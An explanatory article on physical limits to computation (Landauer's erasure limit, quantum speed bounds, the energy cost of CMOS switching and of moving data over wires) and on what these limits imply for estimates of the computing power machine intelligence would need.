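# Physical limits on circuits and what they imply for estimates of machine intelligence

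## What limits a circuit, and what is being estimated?

Physical limits on computation are the bounds that natural law, materials and engineering set on how much computing a machine can do with a given amount of energy, space and time. Chip designers study them to learn how far hardware can improve. People also use them in arguments about machine intelligence, to estimate how much computing a mind needs, how good chips could get, and whether a machine could ever match a human brain. These arguments easily go wrong because "the limit" may mean a law of nature, a property of one kind of transistor, or what a company can afford to build this year.

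### The parts of a computer

A digital computer represents everything as bits, each of which is either 0 or 1. In a present-day chip, a bit is usually a voltage, high for 1 and low for 0. A transistor is a switch that uses one voltage to control another. A few transistors make a logic gate, which turns input bits into an output bit by a fixed rule. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, and a NOT gate outputs the opposite of its input. With AND, NOT and a way to copy a bit, a designer can build a circuit for any logical function, including addition and multiplication. Nearly all present chips use a transistor technology called CMOS, in which a wire or gate loses its stored energy each time it switches.

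The interconnect is the wiring that carries bits between gates, between a chip and its memory, and between chips. Memory holds bits until a circuit uses them. The clock is a regular signal that synchronizes the gates, and in ordinary processors it ticks a few billion times a second (a few gigahertz, or GHz). Latency is the delay between sending a signal or request and receiving the result.

AI programs consist mostly of multiplications and additions, so people measure them in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying or adding two numbers. FLOP/s is the number a machine does per second, and FLOP/J is the number it does per joule of energy. These figures mean little without the precision, which is the number of bits the machine uses to store each number. FP16 means 16 bits, FP8 means 8 and FP4 means 4.

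The Rubin GPU, an AI chip from the American company NVIDIA, has 336 billion transistors on two pieces of silicon. According to NVIDIA, it does up to 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s at FP16, 17.5 × 10^15 at FP8 and 35 × 10^15 at FP4, about nine times the FP16 rate. At 64 bits, which scientific simulations often need, its general-purpose units reach only 33 × 10^12 FLOP/s, about a thousandth of the FP4 rate. NVIDIA also advertises 50 × 10^15 FLOP/s at FP4 for "sparse" data, where many of the numbers are zero and the chip can skip the work. Someone who compares an old chip's FP16 figure with a new chip's sparse FP4 figure will see more than a tenfold improvement that has nothing to do with better transistors.

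These are all peak rates, which a chip reaches only if data arrives fast enough. Rubin's memory delivers 19.2 × 10^12 bytes a second. An FP8 number takes one byte, so the chip has to do about 900 operations for every number it fetches to keep all its arithmetic hardware busy.

### Energy, area and time

Every operation uses energy, which ends up as heat. Every gate, wire and memory cell takes up area, and every step takes time. A designer can usually reduce energy, area or time only by increasing one of the others.

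The power that a switching circuit draws grows with its clock rate and with the square of its supply voltage, so lowering the voltage saves a lot of energy but makes the transistors slower. Markov's 2014 review in *Nature*, *Limits on fundamental limits to computation*, put the possible saving at a hundredfold for circuits that run close to the voltage at which transistors barely switch. Designers can recover the lost speed by running many slow circuits side by side, but this takes more chip area and only works if the task splits into parts. Intel tried the opposite course with a 4 GHz processor and cancelled it in 2004 because the chip concentrated so much heat that it needed awkward cooling.

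Wires involve a similar trade-off. A thicker copper wire carries signals faster because it has less resistance, but it leaves less room for other wires. Designers also speed up long wires by breaking them up with repeaters, which are gates that strengthen the signal but compute nothing. Repeaters take up area and use energy, and Markov reports that they made up 50 to 80% of all gates in the high-performance chips of 2014.

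Better design can improve the tradeoff among the three budgets. One method for choosing each gate's size and voltage saved 30% of the power in Intel chips. But an estimate that accounts for only one budget, for example by counting operations per joule and ignoring how long a signal takes to cross the machine, may describe a computer that nobody could build.

### Three things people want to know

Arguments about physics and machine intelligence contain three different estimates, and people often run them together.

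- **How much computing suffices for human-level performance?** The answer is a number of FLOP/s for running a system, or a total number of FLOP for training it. Many attempts start from the brain. An amount that suffices need not be the least that would do, since a better algorithm might manage with less.
- **How much computing could anyone ever have?** This depends on how far FLOP/J can rise and how much power people are willing to supply. For a sense of the present scale, NVIDIA specifies a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin GPUs at 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP/s (FP4, without the sparse discount), which comes to 1.4 × 10^13 FLOP/J at peak.
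- **How fast could a machine think, or finish its training?** More chips raise the total FLOP/s, but they don't shorten a chain of steps in which each step has to wait for the one before. Latency matters here at least as much as arithmetic.

To show that physics rules out human-level AI, someone would need to show that the minimum computing it requires is more than anyone could have, or that it would run too slowly to be useful. An estimate of how much computing is enough can't show this alone, however high the estimate is, because less might also be enough.

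### Loose and tight limits

Markov classifies limits by how much they constrain real machines. A tight limit obstructs long-term improvement in something engineers care about, such as speed or energy use, while a loose limit is so far from practice that engineers can ignore it.

Engineers sometimes find ways around limits that look tight. Chip makers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask, and diffraction blurs the image. With the industry's 193-nanometre lasers and the best available lenses, the standard formula (the Abbe limit) gives a smallest spot of about 193/2.8, or 69 nanometres. If the smallest spot set the smallest feature, the lasers would have failed at transistors with 65-nanometre features, but manufacturers went on to use them for the chip generations from 45 down to 14 nanometres. The light still diffracted as before, so they lit the mask asymmetrically, calculated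 how the light would blur the pattern, and shifted the edges of the mask until the blurred image came out right, even if the mask no longer looked much like the circuit.

Engineers have also overestimated how fast circuits would improve. The industry's consensus roadmap at first predicted that processors of the 45-nanometre generation would run at 10 GHz, but they ran at 3 to 4 GHz. The fact that clever engineering might overcome a limit is weak evidence that it will do so soon.

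Markov found that few of the more fundamental limits were even reasonably tight. The exception he singled out comes from the time signals need to travel through space. He judged the limits that link energy to speed far too loose to hold back practical computers.

### The ultimate laptop

The best-known of those loose limits began as a conjecture in Bremermann (1962), *Optimization through evolution and recombination*, which proposed that no machine or organism can process more than 2 × 10^47 bits per second per gram of its mass. A mass m contains an energy of mc², where c is the speed of light. Bremermann took Heisenberg's uncertainty principle to mean that a measurement lasting a time t can't distinguish energies closer together than h/t, where h is Planck's constant (6.6 × 10^-34 joule-seconds). Dividing mc² by h/t gives mc²t/h, or at most mc²/h bits per second. The review *Quantum speed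 limits* (2017) notes that physicists have largely disputed this derivation, because the uncertainty principle does not restrict measurements in that way.

In the 1990s, Margolus and Levitin gave a sounder version in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*. They proved that a quantum system with average energy E above its lowest possible energy needs at least a time h/4E to change into a fully distinguishable state. A quantum state is a sum of components, each of which oscillates at a rate proportional to its energy. The state becomes distinguishable from its starting point only once the components are far enough out of step, which takes longer at low energy. For a long run through many different states, the maximum rate is 2E/h, so an extra joule can add at most about 3 × 10^33 operations per second. The system must contain this energy but need not use it up. The Landauer limit, which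 is the least heat released by erasing a bit, is a separate limit.

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Lloyd applied the theorem to an imaginary "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. If all its mass-energy, 9 × 10^16 joules, went into flipping bits at the maximum rate of 4E/h, the laptop would do 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second.

That is about 10^29 times the figure for the 100-megawatt site. The comparison is rough, since one FLOP takes many bit operations and the site weighs vastly more than a kilogram, but adjusting for these differences would not close the gap. The computer would also be unlike an ordinary laptop, because all its matter would have turned into radiation at more than half a billion degrees. Lloyd calculated that even if only one in ten billion operations went wrong, the computer would have to take in and give off 4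 × 10^26 watts to correct the errors, about the power output of the Sun.

Lloyd gives two reasons why real computers fall short of the physical limits. Nearly all of their energy is in the mass of their particles, where it isn't available for computing, and they use billions of electrons to register one bit, which makes them reliable and possible to manufacture. A machine of ordinary matter that stored one bit on each atomic nucleus might in principle reach 10^40 operations per second. But reading out 10^23 bits one after another, at a trillion bits per second, would take thousands of years.

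The Margolus–Levitin bound is far from limiting a transistor's speed, even when applied only to its switching energy rather than its full mass-energy. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (Reilly and Lloyd, 2025) puts the switching energy of a 5-nanometre transistor at about 10^-16 joules. At that energy, the bound allows a flip in under 2 × 10^-18 seconds. One tick of a 3 GHz clock lasts about 200 million times longer. A signal passes through a dozen or more gates in a tick, but each gate still has millions of times longer than the bound requires.

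The bound is too loose to be useful for forecasting. Moore's law is the trend by which chips have roughly doubled in capability every two years. Lloyd estimated that the trend would take 250 years to reach the ultimate laptop. *The ultimate speed limit for computers* (Physics Today, 2009) reports Levitin's estimate that it would reach the quantum limit in 75 to 80 years, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's doubt that it would last more than 20. The industry roadmap that Markov cites projected that it would last 10 to 20 years from 2014, for reasons of technology and cost unrelated to Planck's constant.

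Applying the theorem to a computer's speed also assumes that each operation puts the machine into a new, fully distinguishable state. Ordinary digital circuits work this way, but Jordan (2017), *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, described a quantum system that does not. The timing of each of its operations is very uncertain, but the uncertainties are correlated, so the order stays fixed. The whole computation passes through only about three distinguishable states, however many operations it contains, and its speed relative to its energy has no upper bound. Jordan concluded that a cap on speed requires further assumptions, such as limits on how densely bits can be packed and how fast signals can travel. Whether such a system could work despite noise was an open question, so it has no practical engineering use yet.

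Bremermann had already drawn a conclusion about intelligence from his version of the limit. He calculated that a computer the size of the Earth, running for the age of the Earth, could process about 10^93 bits. Chess has some 10^120 possible sequences of moves, and a grid of 100 by 100 black or white cells has about 10^3000 possible patterns. He inferred that speed alone would not solve pattern recognition or theorem proving. This is right for exhaustive search, and would be even if his bound were wrong by a factor of a billion. Yet computers now beat every human at chess, recognise images and prove theorems, on hardware nowhere near his bound, because their programs don't try every possibility. His numbers are therefore a tolerable guide to how much computing is available, but they greatly overestimate how much these tasks require. Bremermann himself looked for better methods in the second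 half of the paper.

### Physics, technology and present engineering

Limits on circuits differ in what they apply to as well as in how tight they are. Some follow from physics alone and hold for any machine that meets their assumptions. Others apply to one technology, such as CMOS, and a different kind of switch might not be subject to them. The rest reflect present engineering or cost and change from year to year.

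Each kind of bound applies to the energy of a single switching event. Markov gives about 200 millivolts as the lowest supply voltage at which transistors can operate, which is about a fifth of the usual voltage. Switching energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, so a transistor that now uses 10^-16 joules per switch would use about a twenty-fifth of that at 200 millivolts, if nothing else changed.

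| Kind of bound | Energy per switch or erased bit | What would get below it |
|---|---|---|
| Present engineering | about 10^-16 J | lower voltage, smaller transistors, better design |
| CMOS at its lowest voltage | about 4 × 10^-18 J | smaller transistors, or another kind of switch |
| Physics (Landauer limit) | about 3 × 10^-21 J | not erasing the bit |

A forecast for the next decade depends mostly on the first two rows. A claim that no machine could ever do something requires a bound from physics that is tight for the machine in question. The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of more than 30,000, so an author who uses the wrong row can misjudge the room for improvement by that much, even with every physical constant correct.

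## How little energy can it take to erase or switch a bit?

The Landauer limit is the least heat that erasing one bit can release, and it follows from the second law of thermodynamics. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, proposed it in 1961, and nobody tested it directly until 2012. Real switches use far more energy, partly because they have to be reliable and partly because of how CMOS handles electric charge.

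### From two possible states to one

A single gas particle in a box at temperature T, with a thin wall across the middle, can store one bit. The bit is 0 if the particle is on the left and 1 if it is on the right. Erasing the bit means getting the particle to the left side without first looking where it is, so the same procedure must work from either starting point.

1. Remove the wall. In principle this takes no energy. The particle now wanders through the whole volume V.
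2. Push a piston in slowly from the right until it reaches the middle. The particle keeps hitting the piston and exerts an average pressure of kT/V, as one particle of an ideal gas does. Adding up pressure times change in volume, from V down to V/2, gives a total work of kT ln 2.
3. Put the wall back and withdraw the piston. The particle is on the left, wherever it began.

The surroundings keep the box at temperature T, so the particle has the same average energy at the end as at the start. All the work has therefore gone into the surroundings as heat. At 300 K, kT is 4.1 × 10^-21 joules and ln 2 is 0.693, so the heat, kT ln 2, is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

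The same limit can be derived without a piston. A system that could be in any of N equally likely states has an entropy of k ln N. Resetting an unknown bit to 0 reduces its possible states from two to one, so its entropy falls from k ln 2 to zero. By the second law, total entropy can't fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. Their entropy gain is the heat they absorb divided by their temperature T, so they must absorb at least kT ln 2 of heat. Real memories usually have an energy barrier between two low points, or wells, instead of the wall, but the number of states is the same.

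Running a computer cold doesn't lower the minimum total energy, even though the limit is proportional to temperature. A refrigerator needs work to pump the heat out to a warm room, and even an ideal one uses enough to bring the total back to kT ln 2 at room temperature.

The limit is also lower for erasure that sometimes fails. If the procedure succeeds with probability p, the minimum becomes kT[ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]. At an 80% success rate this is 0.19 kT, so an experiment may seem to beat the limit only because some of its erasures fail.

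### What the limit covers

The limit applies to the loss of information, which happens whenever two situations that could be told apart no longer can be. The standard example in Bennett and Landauer (1985), *The Fundamental Physical Limits of Computation*, is the AND gate. When it outputs 0, its inputs could have been 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0, and the output doesn't show which. If all four input pairs are equally likely and the circuit keeps no copy of them, each use of the gate loses 1.19 bits on average and so dissipates at least 0.82 kT of energy on average.

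A NOT gate loses nothing, because its output reveals its input, and so the limit sets no minimum for it. Nor does it set one for sending a signal, since a bit that moves from one place to another still exists. (Real wires do use a lot of energy, for other reasons.)

Bennett and Landauer went further and argued that computation itself has no minimum energy. They imagined a machine that moves balls through pipes filled with an ideal fluid. Friction in the fluid is proportional to speed, so the machine can waste as little energy as desired if the balls move slowly enough. They gave the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA as a natural example. It works by random thermal motion with a slight forward push, and it dissipates less energy per copied letter when the push is weaker and the copying slower. A general-purpose computer of this kind would have to avoid discarding its intermediate results, which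 is the aim of reversible computing.

It follows that multiplying a number of operations by kT ln 2 gives a true minimum only if each operation discards a bit.

### Laboratory tests

Landauer's argument had persistent critics inside and outside physics, so experimental tests were important. Because the heat from one erasure is far too small to measure with a thermometer, experimenters in most of the tests tracked the position of a small object and calculated the work and heat from the forces they applied to it.

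*Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) gives the full account of the first test, which their group published in 2012. They held a glass bead, two micrometres across, in water with a laser that jumped between two spots 10,000 times a second. The bead sat in one of two wells about a micrometre apart. To erase the bit, they dimmed the laser to lower the barrier between the wells, moved the water cell so that the drag pushed the bead towards the chosen well, and then raised the barrier again. The average heat fell when they erased the bit more slowly, and a fit to the data levelled off at 0.72 kT, close to the predicted 0.69 kT. However, the bead sometimes escaped while the barrier was rising, so at most about 95% of erasures succeeded. The published averages include only runs in which the push had put the bead in the correct well.

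Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, removed this weakness. A camera located a fluorescent particle 200 nanometres wide every 10 milliseconds, and a computer then applied the electric force that a double well would have exerted on it. This let them use a higher barrier, which the particle never crossed by accident. Complete erasure took 0.71 ± 0.03 kT of work in the slow limit. They also ran a control in which they lowered and raised the barrier in the same way but didn't tilt the well towards one side. The particle then ended up in either well, so no information was lost, and the process took only 0.05 ± 0.03 kT. The control is the most convincing part of the experiment, because it ties the work required to the halving of possible states. Individual erasures often took less work than the limit, and some drew energy from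 the water, as expected, because the limit applies to the average.

Hong, Lambson and colleagues (2016) tested something much closer to computer hardware than beads in water. In *Experimental test of Landauer's principle in single-bit operations on nanomagnetic memory bits*, they used magnets less than 100 nanometres wide, which point up for one value and down for the other. One magnetic field removed the barrier between the two directions and a second pushed the magnets into the chosen one. They measured the response of about 10,000 magnets at once with reflected laser light and calculated the energy loss per magnet. Five trials at room temperature gave 1.45 ± 0.35 kT, and a set of runs between 300 and 400 K gave 1.0 ± 0.22 kT. Both results are above the limit, by up to about two standard deviations, and the team attributed most of the excess to slightly misaligned magnets.

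None of these figures includes the energy used by the apparatus. Hong and colleagues left out their electromagnets, and Jun and colleagues left out the camera, the lamp and the computer. The experiments confirm the minimum for the bit itself, but a working memory device would also need energy for whatever controls it.

### The cost of erasing quickly

All these results are for slow erasure. Hong and colleagues took 20 minutes for a full sweep of the magnetic field. Erasing faster takes more energy for the same reason that swimming faster does. An object that covers the same distance through a fluid in half the time moves at twice the speed and meets twice the drag, so moving it takes twice the energy.

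Proesmans, Ehrich and Bechhoefer (2020), in *Finite-time Landauer principle*, worked out the least possible cost for a bit that moves through a medium with strong friction, assuming complete control over the forces. It is kT ln 2 plus a term inversely proportional to the time τ:

kT ln 2 + a × kT × (variance of the position) / (D × τ)

Here D is the diffusion coefficient, which measures how fast the object spreads out by random motion, and a lies between 1/2 and 2. The lower value applies to very fast erasure, which pushes the particle only just across the boundary and then lets it settle into the well. This halves the distance the particle is pushed in the same time, which cuts the loss to a quarter. In the bead and feedback-trap experiments, the extra term was three to six times larger than this optimum.

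Whether an erasure counts as fast depends on how quickly the object settles by itself. Dago, Pereda and colleagues (2021), in *Information and thermodynamics*, used a tiny vibrating beam in air, which settles within a few milliseconds. They reached the Landauer limit to within 1%, and an erasure that took about 100 milliseconds used only 10% more energy than the limit. Earlier experiments had needed around 30 seconds to get close. The extra energy needed for speed therefore doesn't rule out fast computers that work near the limit, as long as their parts settle much faster than the computer needs to switch them.

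In *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026) erased a bit stored in a similar beam faster than the beam's settling time. The beam had no time to pass its heat to the air, so it warmed up as they compressed its range of motion. For a weakly damped bit, this raises the minimum work from kT ln 2 to kT, before any loss to friction. With a simple steady ramp, the beam ended in the wrong well in more than a tenth of the fastest runs. The team trained a neural network on a simulation of the beam to find better ways of driving it. For erasures lasting one vibration, about a thousandth of a second, the learned method used a quarter of the work, and over the range of fast erasures it failed 0.1 to 1% of the time.

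Better timing also helps electronic bits. In *Minimally dissipative information erasure in a quantum dot via thermodynamic length* (2022), Scandi, Barker and colleagues stored a bit as the presence or absence of one electron on a speck of semiconductor at 0.1 K, and erased it by raising the electron's energy until it left. With a steady ramp, more complete erasure wasted more heat. When they raised the energy slowly at first, while the electron was still likely to be there, and quickly at the end, the wasted heat levelled off as erasure became more complete. In theory, quantum effects could reduce the heat further. *Approaching the Landauer Bound without Slowing Down* (2024) proposes using coherence between states of equal energy to approach the limit in a finite time, though this requires more quantum resources.

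### Why a usable switch needs more

A bit that needs only kT ln 2 to erase is of little use if thermal motion flips it. At temperature T, the chance that thermal motion gives a bit enough energy to jump a barrier of height E at a given moment is about exp(−E/kT).

The glass bead followed this rule closely. It jumped about every 10 seconds with a barrier of 2.2 kT and about every 3,000 seconds with a barrier of 8 kT. The formula predicts that raising the barrier by 5.8 kT makes jumps 330 times rarer, and they became about 300 times rarer.

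Suppose that a chip has 10^10 switches, each working 10^9 times a second, and that its designer will accept one thermal error a year. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the number of chances for an error is

10^10 × 10^9 × 3 × 10^7 = 3 × 10^26.

For one error a year, exp(−E/kT) must be one in 3 × 10^26. Taking logarithms gives E = kT × ln(3 × 10^26), or about 61 kT. That is 2.5 × 10^-19 joules, nearly 90 times the Landauer limit.

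The answer hardly depends on these crude assumptions. Ten times as many switches would add only 2.3 kT to the required barrier. If thermal noise could flip a switch at a thousand moments per clock cycle instead of one, the barrier would have to rise by about 7 kT.

A designer could also accept a lower barrier and correct the resulting errors. But correcting an error discards the record of what went wrong, as Bennett and Landauer noted, so this uses energy too.

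Present chips still use well above this level of energy. At 10^-16 joules per switch, a transistor uses about 400 times the energy of a 61 kT barrier, so the need to prevent random thermal flips does not explain its high energy use.

### When the barrier's energy is lost

A bit can be switched reliably without turning 60 kT into heat. Jun and colleagues protected their bit with a barrier of 13 kT but lost only 0.71 kT when they erased it, and Dago and colleagues lost about 0.70 kT using a beam with a barrier of over 10 kT. Both groups lowered the barrier before moving the bit and raised it again afterwards. If this happens slowly, the energy that goes in at one stage comes back at another. When no information is erased, the energy loss can be even smaller. The 2024 review *Landauer Bound in the Context of Minimal Physical Principles* describes a logically reversible operation on a bit with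 an energy of 30 kT that dissipated 0.01 kT.

CMOS circuits lose their stored energy each time they switch instead of recovering it, so making their signals stronger and more reliable takes more energy.

DRAM, the main working memory of most computers, stores each bit as charge on a capacitor connected to a single transistor. In *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells*, Shimizu, Chida and colleagues (2025) built a silicon cell of this type in which they could count single electrons at room temperature. Even when they gave each step of the erasure as long as it needed, it released more heat than the Landauer limit, and the excess grew as they made errors rarer.

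This is because a capacitor has only one well. At any given voltage it settles to one amount of charge, so a stored 0 and a stored 1 can't both be at rest. When the transistor connects the capacitor to its supply line, the charge moves towards the middle and releases heat, no matter how slowly the engineer then changes the voltage.

Shimizu, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Charge discreteness and the energy efficiency of information erasure*, calculated how much heat this releases. For a cell with many electrons, it is ½kT × z², where z is the number of standard deviations between the average charge and the dividing line between 0 and 1. Erasure with an error rate of one in a thousand releases about 4.8 kT, and one in 10^15 about 32 kT. At the chip example's error rate of one in 3 × 10^26, the formula gives about 58 kT, which is almost the height of the barrier. The conclusion that the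 heat must equal the barrier height is therefore nearly right for charge on an ordinary capacitor, but wrong as a law for all memories.

By the same calculation, a cell can reach the Landauer limit if its capacitor is so small that adding one electron takes much more energy than kT. The cell then holds either zero or one extra electron and behaves like a true two-state system. At room temperature, this requires a capacitance below 10^-18 farads. The team considers this within reach of existing single-electron devices, but a signal of about one electron is hard to read, and they left the question of how much energy reading it would take for future work.

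Ordinary operation wastes more energy than the formula gives, because the supply voltage jumps abruptly. *Optimal control of bit erasure in stochastic random access memory* (Chen and Limmer, 2026) models a DRAM cell with a very small capacitor of 6 × 10^-17 farads. Discharging it all at once releases all the stored energy if the bit was a 1 and none if it was a 0. At 0.16 volts, a fraction of the usual supply, the average is about 90 kT. Lowering the voltage gradually releases less. But in SRAM, the faster type of memory found on processor chips, a long erasure uses more energy than a moderately quick one, because SRAM draws current all the time to hold its bits.

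Connecting a bit to a circuit may also raise the minimum energy needed to erase it. *Extra cost of erasure due to quantum lifetime broadening* (2024) calculates that, for a single-electron bit between two electrodes, the voltage across the bit and the blurring of its energy level both add to this minimum, and may add much more than temperature does.

### Computing with thermal noise

An ordinary chip needs high barriers to keep thermal noise from spoiling its answers. Thermodynamic computing uses that noise as part of the calculation. A spring at temperature T jiggles, and its average squared displacement is kT divided by its stiffness. Setting the stiffness to s and measuring the jiggling therefore gives 1/s without any division. With many coupled springs, or electrical circuits that behave like them, the stiffnesses form a matrix, and how the parts move together gives the inverse of that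 matrix. A digital computer needs a great many multiplications and additions to invert a large matrix.

Rolandi, Abiuso and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing*, derived a limit for machines of this kind. The machine first spends some time driving its parts from a starting state to the state that encodes the answer, and then spends the remaining time taking measurements. Faster driving wastes more energy, and less measuring gives a less accurate answer. Their limit combines the two:

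wasted energy × total time × (1 − Q) ≥ a constant × kT × (distance)²

The distance measures how far the machine's probability distribution has to move, and Q is the share of the time spent measuring. For a given total time, the squared error is proportional to 1/Q. Raising Q from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the squared error by about 9%, but it leaves a tenth as much time for driving and makes the minimum waste ten times larger. Because the squared error is inversely proportional to the measuring time, each further decimal digit of precision takes about 100 times as long.

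The bound allows the machine to waste as little energy as one likes, given enough time. Reaching the bound is harder, because the ideal way to drive the machine depends on its final state, and so on the answer. Rolandi and colleagues therefore designed driving schemes that don't require knowing the answer in advance and that come reasonably close to the bound in calculations for matrix inversion.

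This does not yet show that such a machine would beat a digital chip. The work is theoretical and does not compare the machine's energy use with that of a GPU on the same problem. It also assumes that measurements use no energy, although a real machine would need amplifiers and converters to make them. Designers can still use the result as a target for prototypes. Two of the six authors work at Normal Computing, which develops this type of hardware.

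In another design, extra energy can reduce errors only up to a point. AlMasri (2026), in *The Thermodynamic Cost of Computing with Heat*, analysed artificial neurons whose inputs and outputs are temperatures. Each neuron's output is the temperature of a reservoir, which fluctuates because the reservoir is small. Dissipating more energy reduces the other sources of error but not this one, so each neuron has a minimum error rate, which only a larger reservoir or a wider gap between hot and cold can lower. The errors also add up from layer to layer. If each neuron goes wrong at least once in a million times, and the network may go wrong at most once in a thousand, it can have at most 1,000 layers. The heat the network dissipates grows in proportion to the number of layers when it is much shallower than this maximum, but rises without limit as it approaches the maximum.

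## Why does moving data cost more energy than computing with it?

Sending a bit through a millimetre of wire takes about a thousand times as much energy as switching one of today's transistors. The wire must be charged before its far end can register a 1, and CMOS circuits lose that energy when the bit changes back to 0. Wires also account for most of the energy a computer uses for memory.

### Charging a wire

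Two conductors separated by an insulator form a capacitor, which holds charge when there is a voltage across it. Its capacitance C is the charge it holds per volt, so at voltage V the charge is CV. A wire on a chip forms a capacitor with the wires beside it and the layers above and below. To send a 1, a transistor connects the wire to the power supply until the wire reaches the supply voltage.

The supply delivers a charge of CV at voltage V, which takes CV² of energy. The wire stores only half of this, because its voltage rises from zero to V as it charges. The other half becomes heat in the transistor and the wire. To send a 0, another transistor connects the wire to ground, and the stored half becomes heat too. A wire with less resistance charges faster but wastes just as much energy.

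Capacitance is proportional to length. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, give about 2 picofarads per centimetre for wires on present chips, or 0.2 picofarads (2 × 10^-13 farads) per millimetre. For a 1 mm wire at 1 volt,

CV² = 2 × 10^-13 × 1² = 2 × 10^-13 joules, or 200 femtojoules (fJ).

This is the energy for a full cycle from 0 to 1 and back. Counting each change of value separately gives ½CV², or 100 fJ. Random data changes the wire's value only half the time, so the average is 50 fJ per bit sent. Published figures can therefore differ by a factor of four without any disagreement about the physics. Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, used 100 fJ per bit per millimetre as a rule of thumb in a 2023 talk, *Energy Efficiency and AI Hardware*. By the same rule, adding two numbers takes about 1 fJ per bit, as much energy as moving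 the bit a hundredth of a millimetre.

A wire uses almost no energy while its value stays the same, and this affects the power draw of whole chips. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) reports that the power draw of NVIDIA's H100 and H200 GPUs, which have a 700-watt limit, differed by up to 100 watts between runs on random data and runs on constant data. In *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory*, Olgun, Galanopoulos and colleagues (2026) read different patterns of bits from 35 memory chips at the same rate. The average current ranged from 1.7 to 3.6 amps, depending on how often the patterns made the internal wires change value.

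### Why arithmetic got cheaper and wires didn't

For about three decades, each generation of chips had transistors 30% smaller in every dimension and a supply voltage 30% lower. The energy needed to switch a transistor is proportional to its capacitance times the square of the voltage. Capacitance fell to 0.7 of its previous value and the square of the voltage to 0.49, so each switch took about a third as much energy. The short wires inside an adder shrank too, so the energy per arithmetic operation fell at nearly the same rate.

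A wire's capacitance per millimetre stayed the same because it depends on the wire's width relative to the gaps around it, and both shrank together. Chips didn't shrink, because designers used the freed space for more transistors. A signal that has to cross an H100 still travels about 28 mm.

Ho and colleagues reviewed the industry's roadmaps from 2007 to 2022 and found that wire capacitance stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre, with no fall forecast for the next 15 years. A better insulator could lower it by at most a factor of about four, since the usual silicon dioxide has a dielectric constant of 4 and empty space has 1. Insulators with constants closest to 1 are often too brittle to survive manufacturing. Spreading the wires out also lowers their capacitance, but it makes the chip bigger and the wires longer. Thinner wires gain resistance faster than they lose capacitance, so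 they are slower.

Lowering the voltage would save energy in both wires and transistors, since the energy each uses scales with the square of the voltage. But voltages stopped falling quickly in the 2000s, at around 1 volt, and are now about 0.7 volts. They are hard to lower further because a transistor never turns off completely. It conducts well once the voltage on its gate (its control terminal) passes a threshold. Below the threshold, a few electrons still have enough thermal energy to get across, and their number falls exponentially as the gate voltage drops. At room temperature, the gate voltage must drop by at least 60 millivolts to cut the current tenfold. This minimum, called the subthreshold slope, is kT/q × ln 10, where q is the charge of an electron. It depends only on temperature and physical constants, so no refinement of an ordinary transistor can improve on it.

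A perfect transistor with a threshold of 360 millivolts therefore leaks a millionth of its threshold current when it is off. With a more typical slope of 90 millivolts per tenfold change in current, it leaks a ten-thousandth. Each further cut of 60 to 90 millivolts in the threshold multiplies the leakage by ten in each of the chip's billions of transistors. If the designer lowers the supply voltage but not the threshold, the transistors barely turn on and the chip slows down.

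There is also a voltage below which logic stops working altogether, because a gate's output is too weak to drive the next gate. Zhai, Blaauw and colleagues (2004), in *Theoretical and Practical Limits of Dynamic Voltage Scaling*, give it as

V = 2 × kT/q × ln(1 + S / 60 mV),

where S is the subthreshold slope. With the ideal slope of 60 millivolts this comes to 36 millivolts, and with 90 it is 48. Ho and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a complex processor at 36 millivolts, since a transistor that is on would carry only about four times the current of one that is off.

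Such a low voltage would waste energy anyway. Zhai and colleagues simulated a chain of 50 NOT gates. As they lowered the supply voltage, the switching energy fell with its square. But below the threshold voltage, the gates slowed exponentially and so leaked for longer during each operation. Total energy was lowest at 200 millivolts, and below 180 millivolts leakage used more energy than switching. Changing the threshold doesn't move this optimum, because a higher threshold reduces leakage and slows the circuit by the same factor. Circuits that are idle much of the time use the least energy at a higher voltage.

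So the 200 millivolts that Markov gives as the lowest operating voltage is close to the point of least energy, and simple gates can work at much lower voltages. But a chip would be very slow at 200 millivolts, and Dally puts the lowest practical voltage at about 0.5 volts. Lowering the voltage from 0.7 to 0.5 volts saves about half the switching energy.

### What each step costs on real chips

*Computing's Energy Problem (and what we can do about it)* (Horowitz, 2014) gives the classic figures. On chips of that period, a 16-bit multiplication took 1.1 picojoules (pJ; 1 pJ = 1,000 fJ). Fetching 64 bits from external memory took 1,300 to 2,600 pJ, or 20 to 40 pJ per bit.

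For newer chips, *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao et al., 2026) and *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli et al., 2026) give energy values based on small test programs that exercise one part of a GPU at a time. *TokenJoule* uses its values to predict the energy of whole AI runs on NVIDIA's A100, a chip from 2020. The predictions were off by 3 to 7% on average without being adjusted to fit the runs, so the values are probably sound.

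| Energy in pJ | Horowitz (2014) | Ho and colleagues (2023) | A100 (Karfakis and colleagues) | H100 (Vartziotis and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit operation | 1.1 (multiplication) | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| A bit sent across the chip | – | 0.6 | 4.7 (from the shared cache) | – |
| A bit read from external memory | 20–40 | 5 | 13.1 | 11.7 |
| A bit sent to another chip | – | 1–10 | 8 | – |

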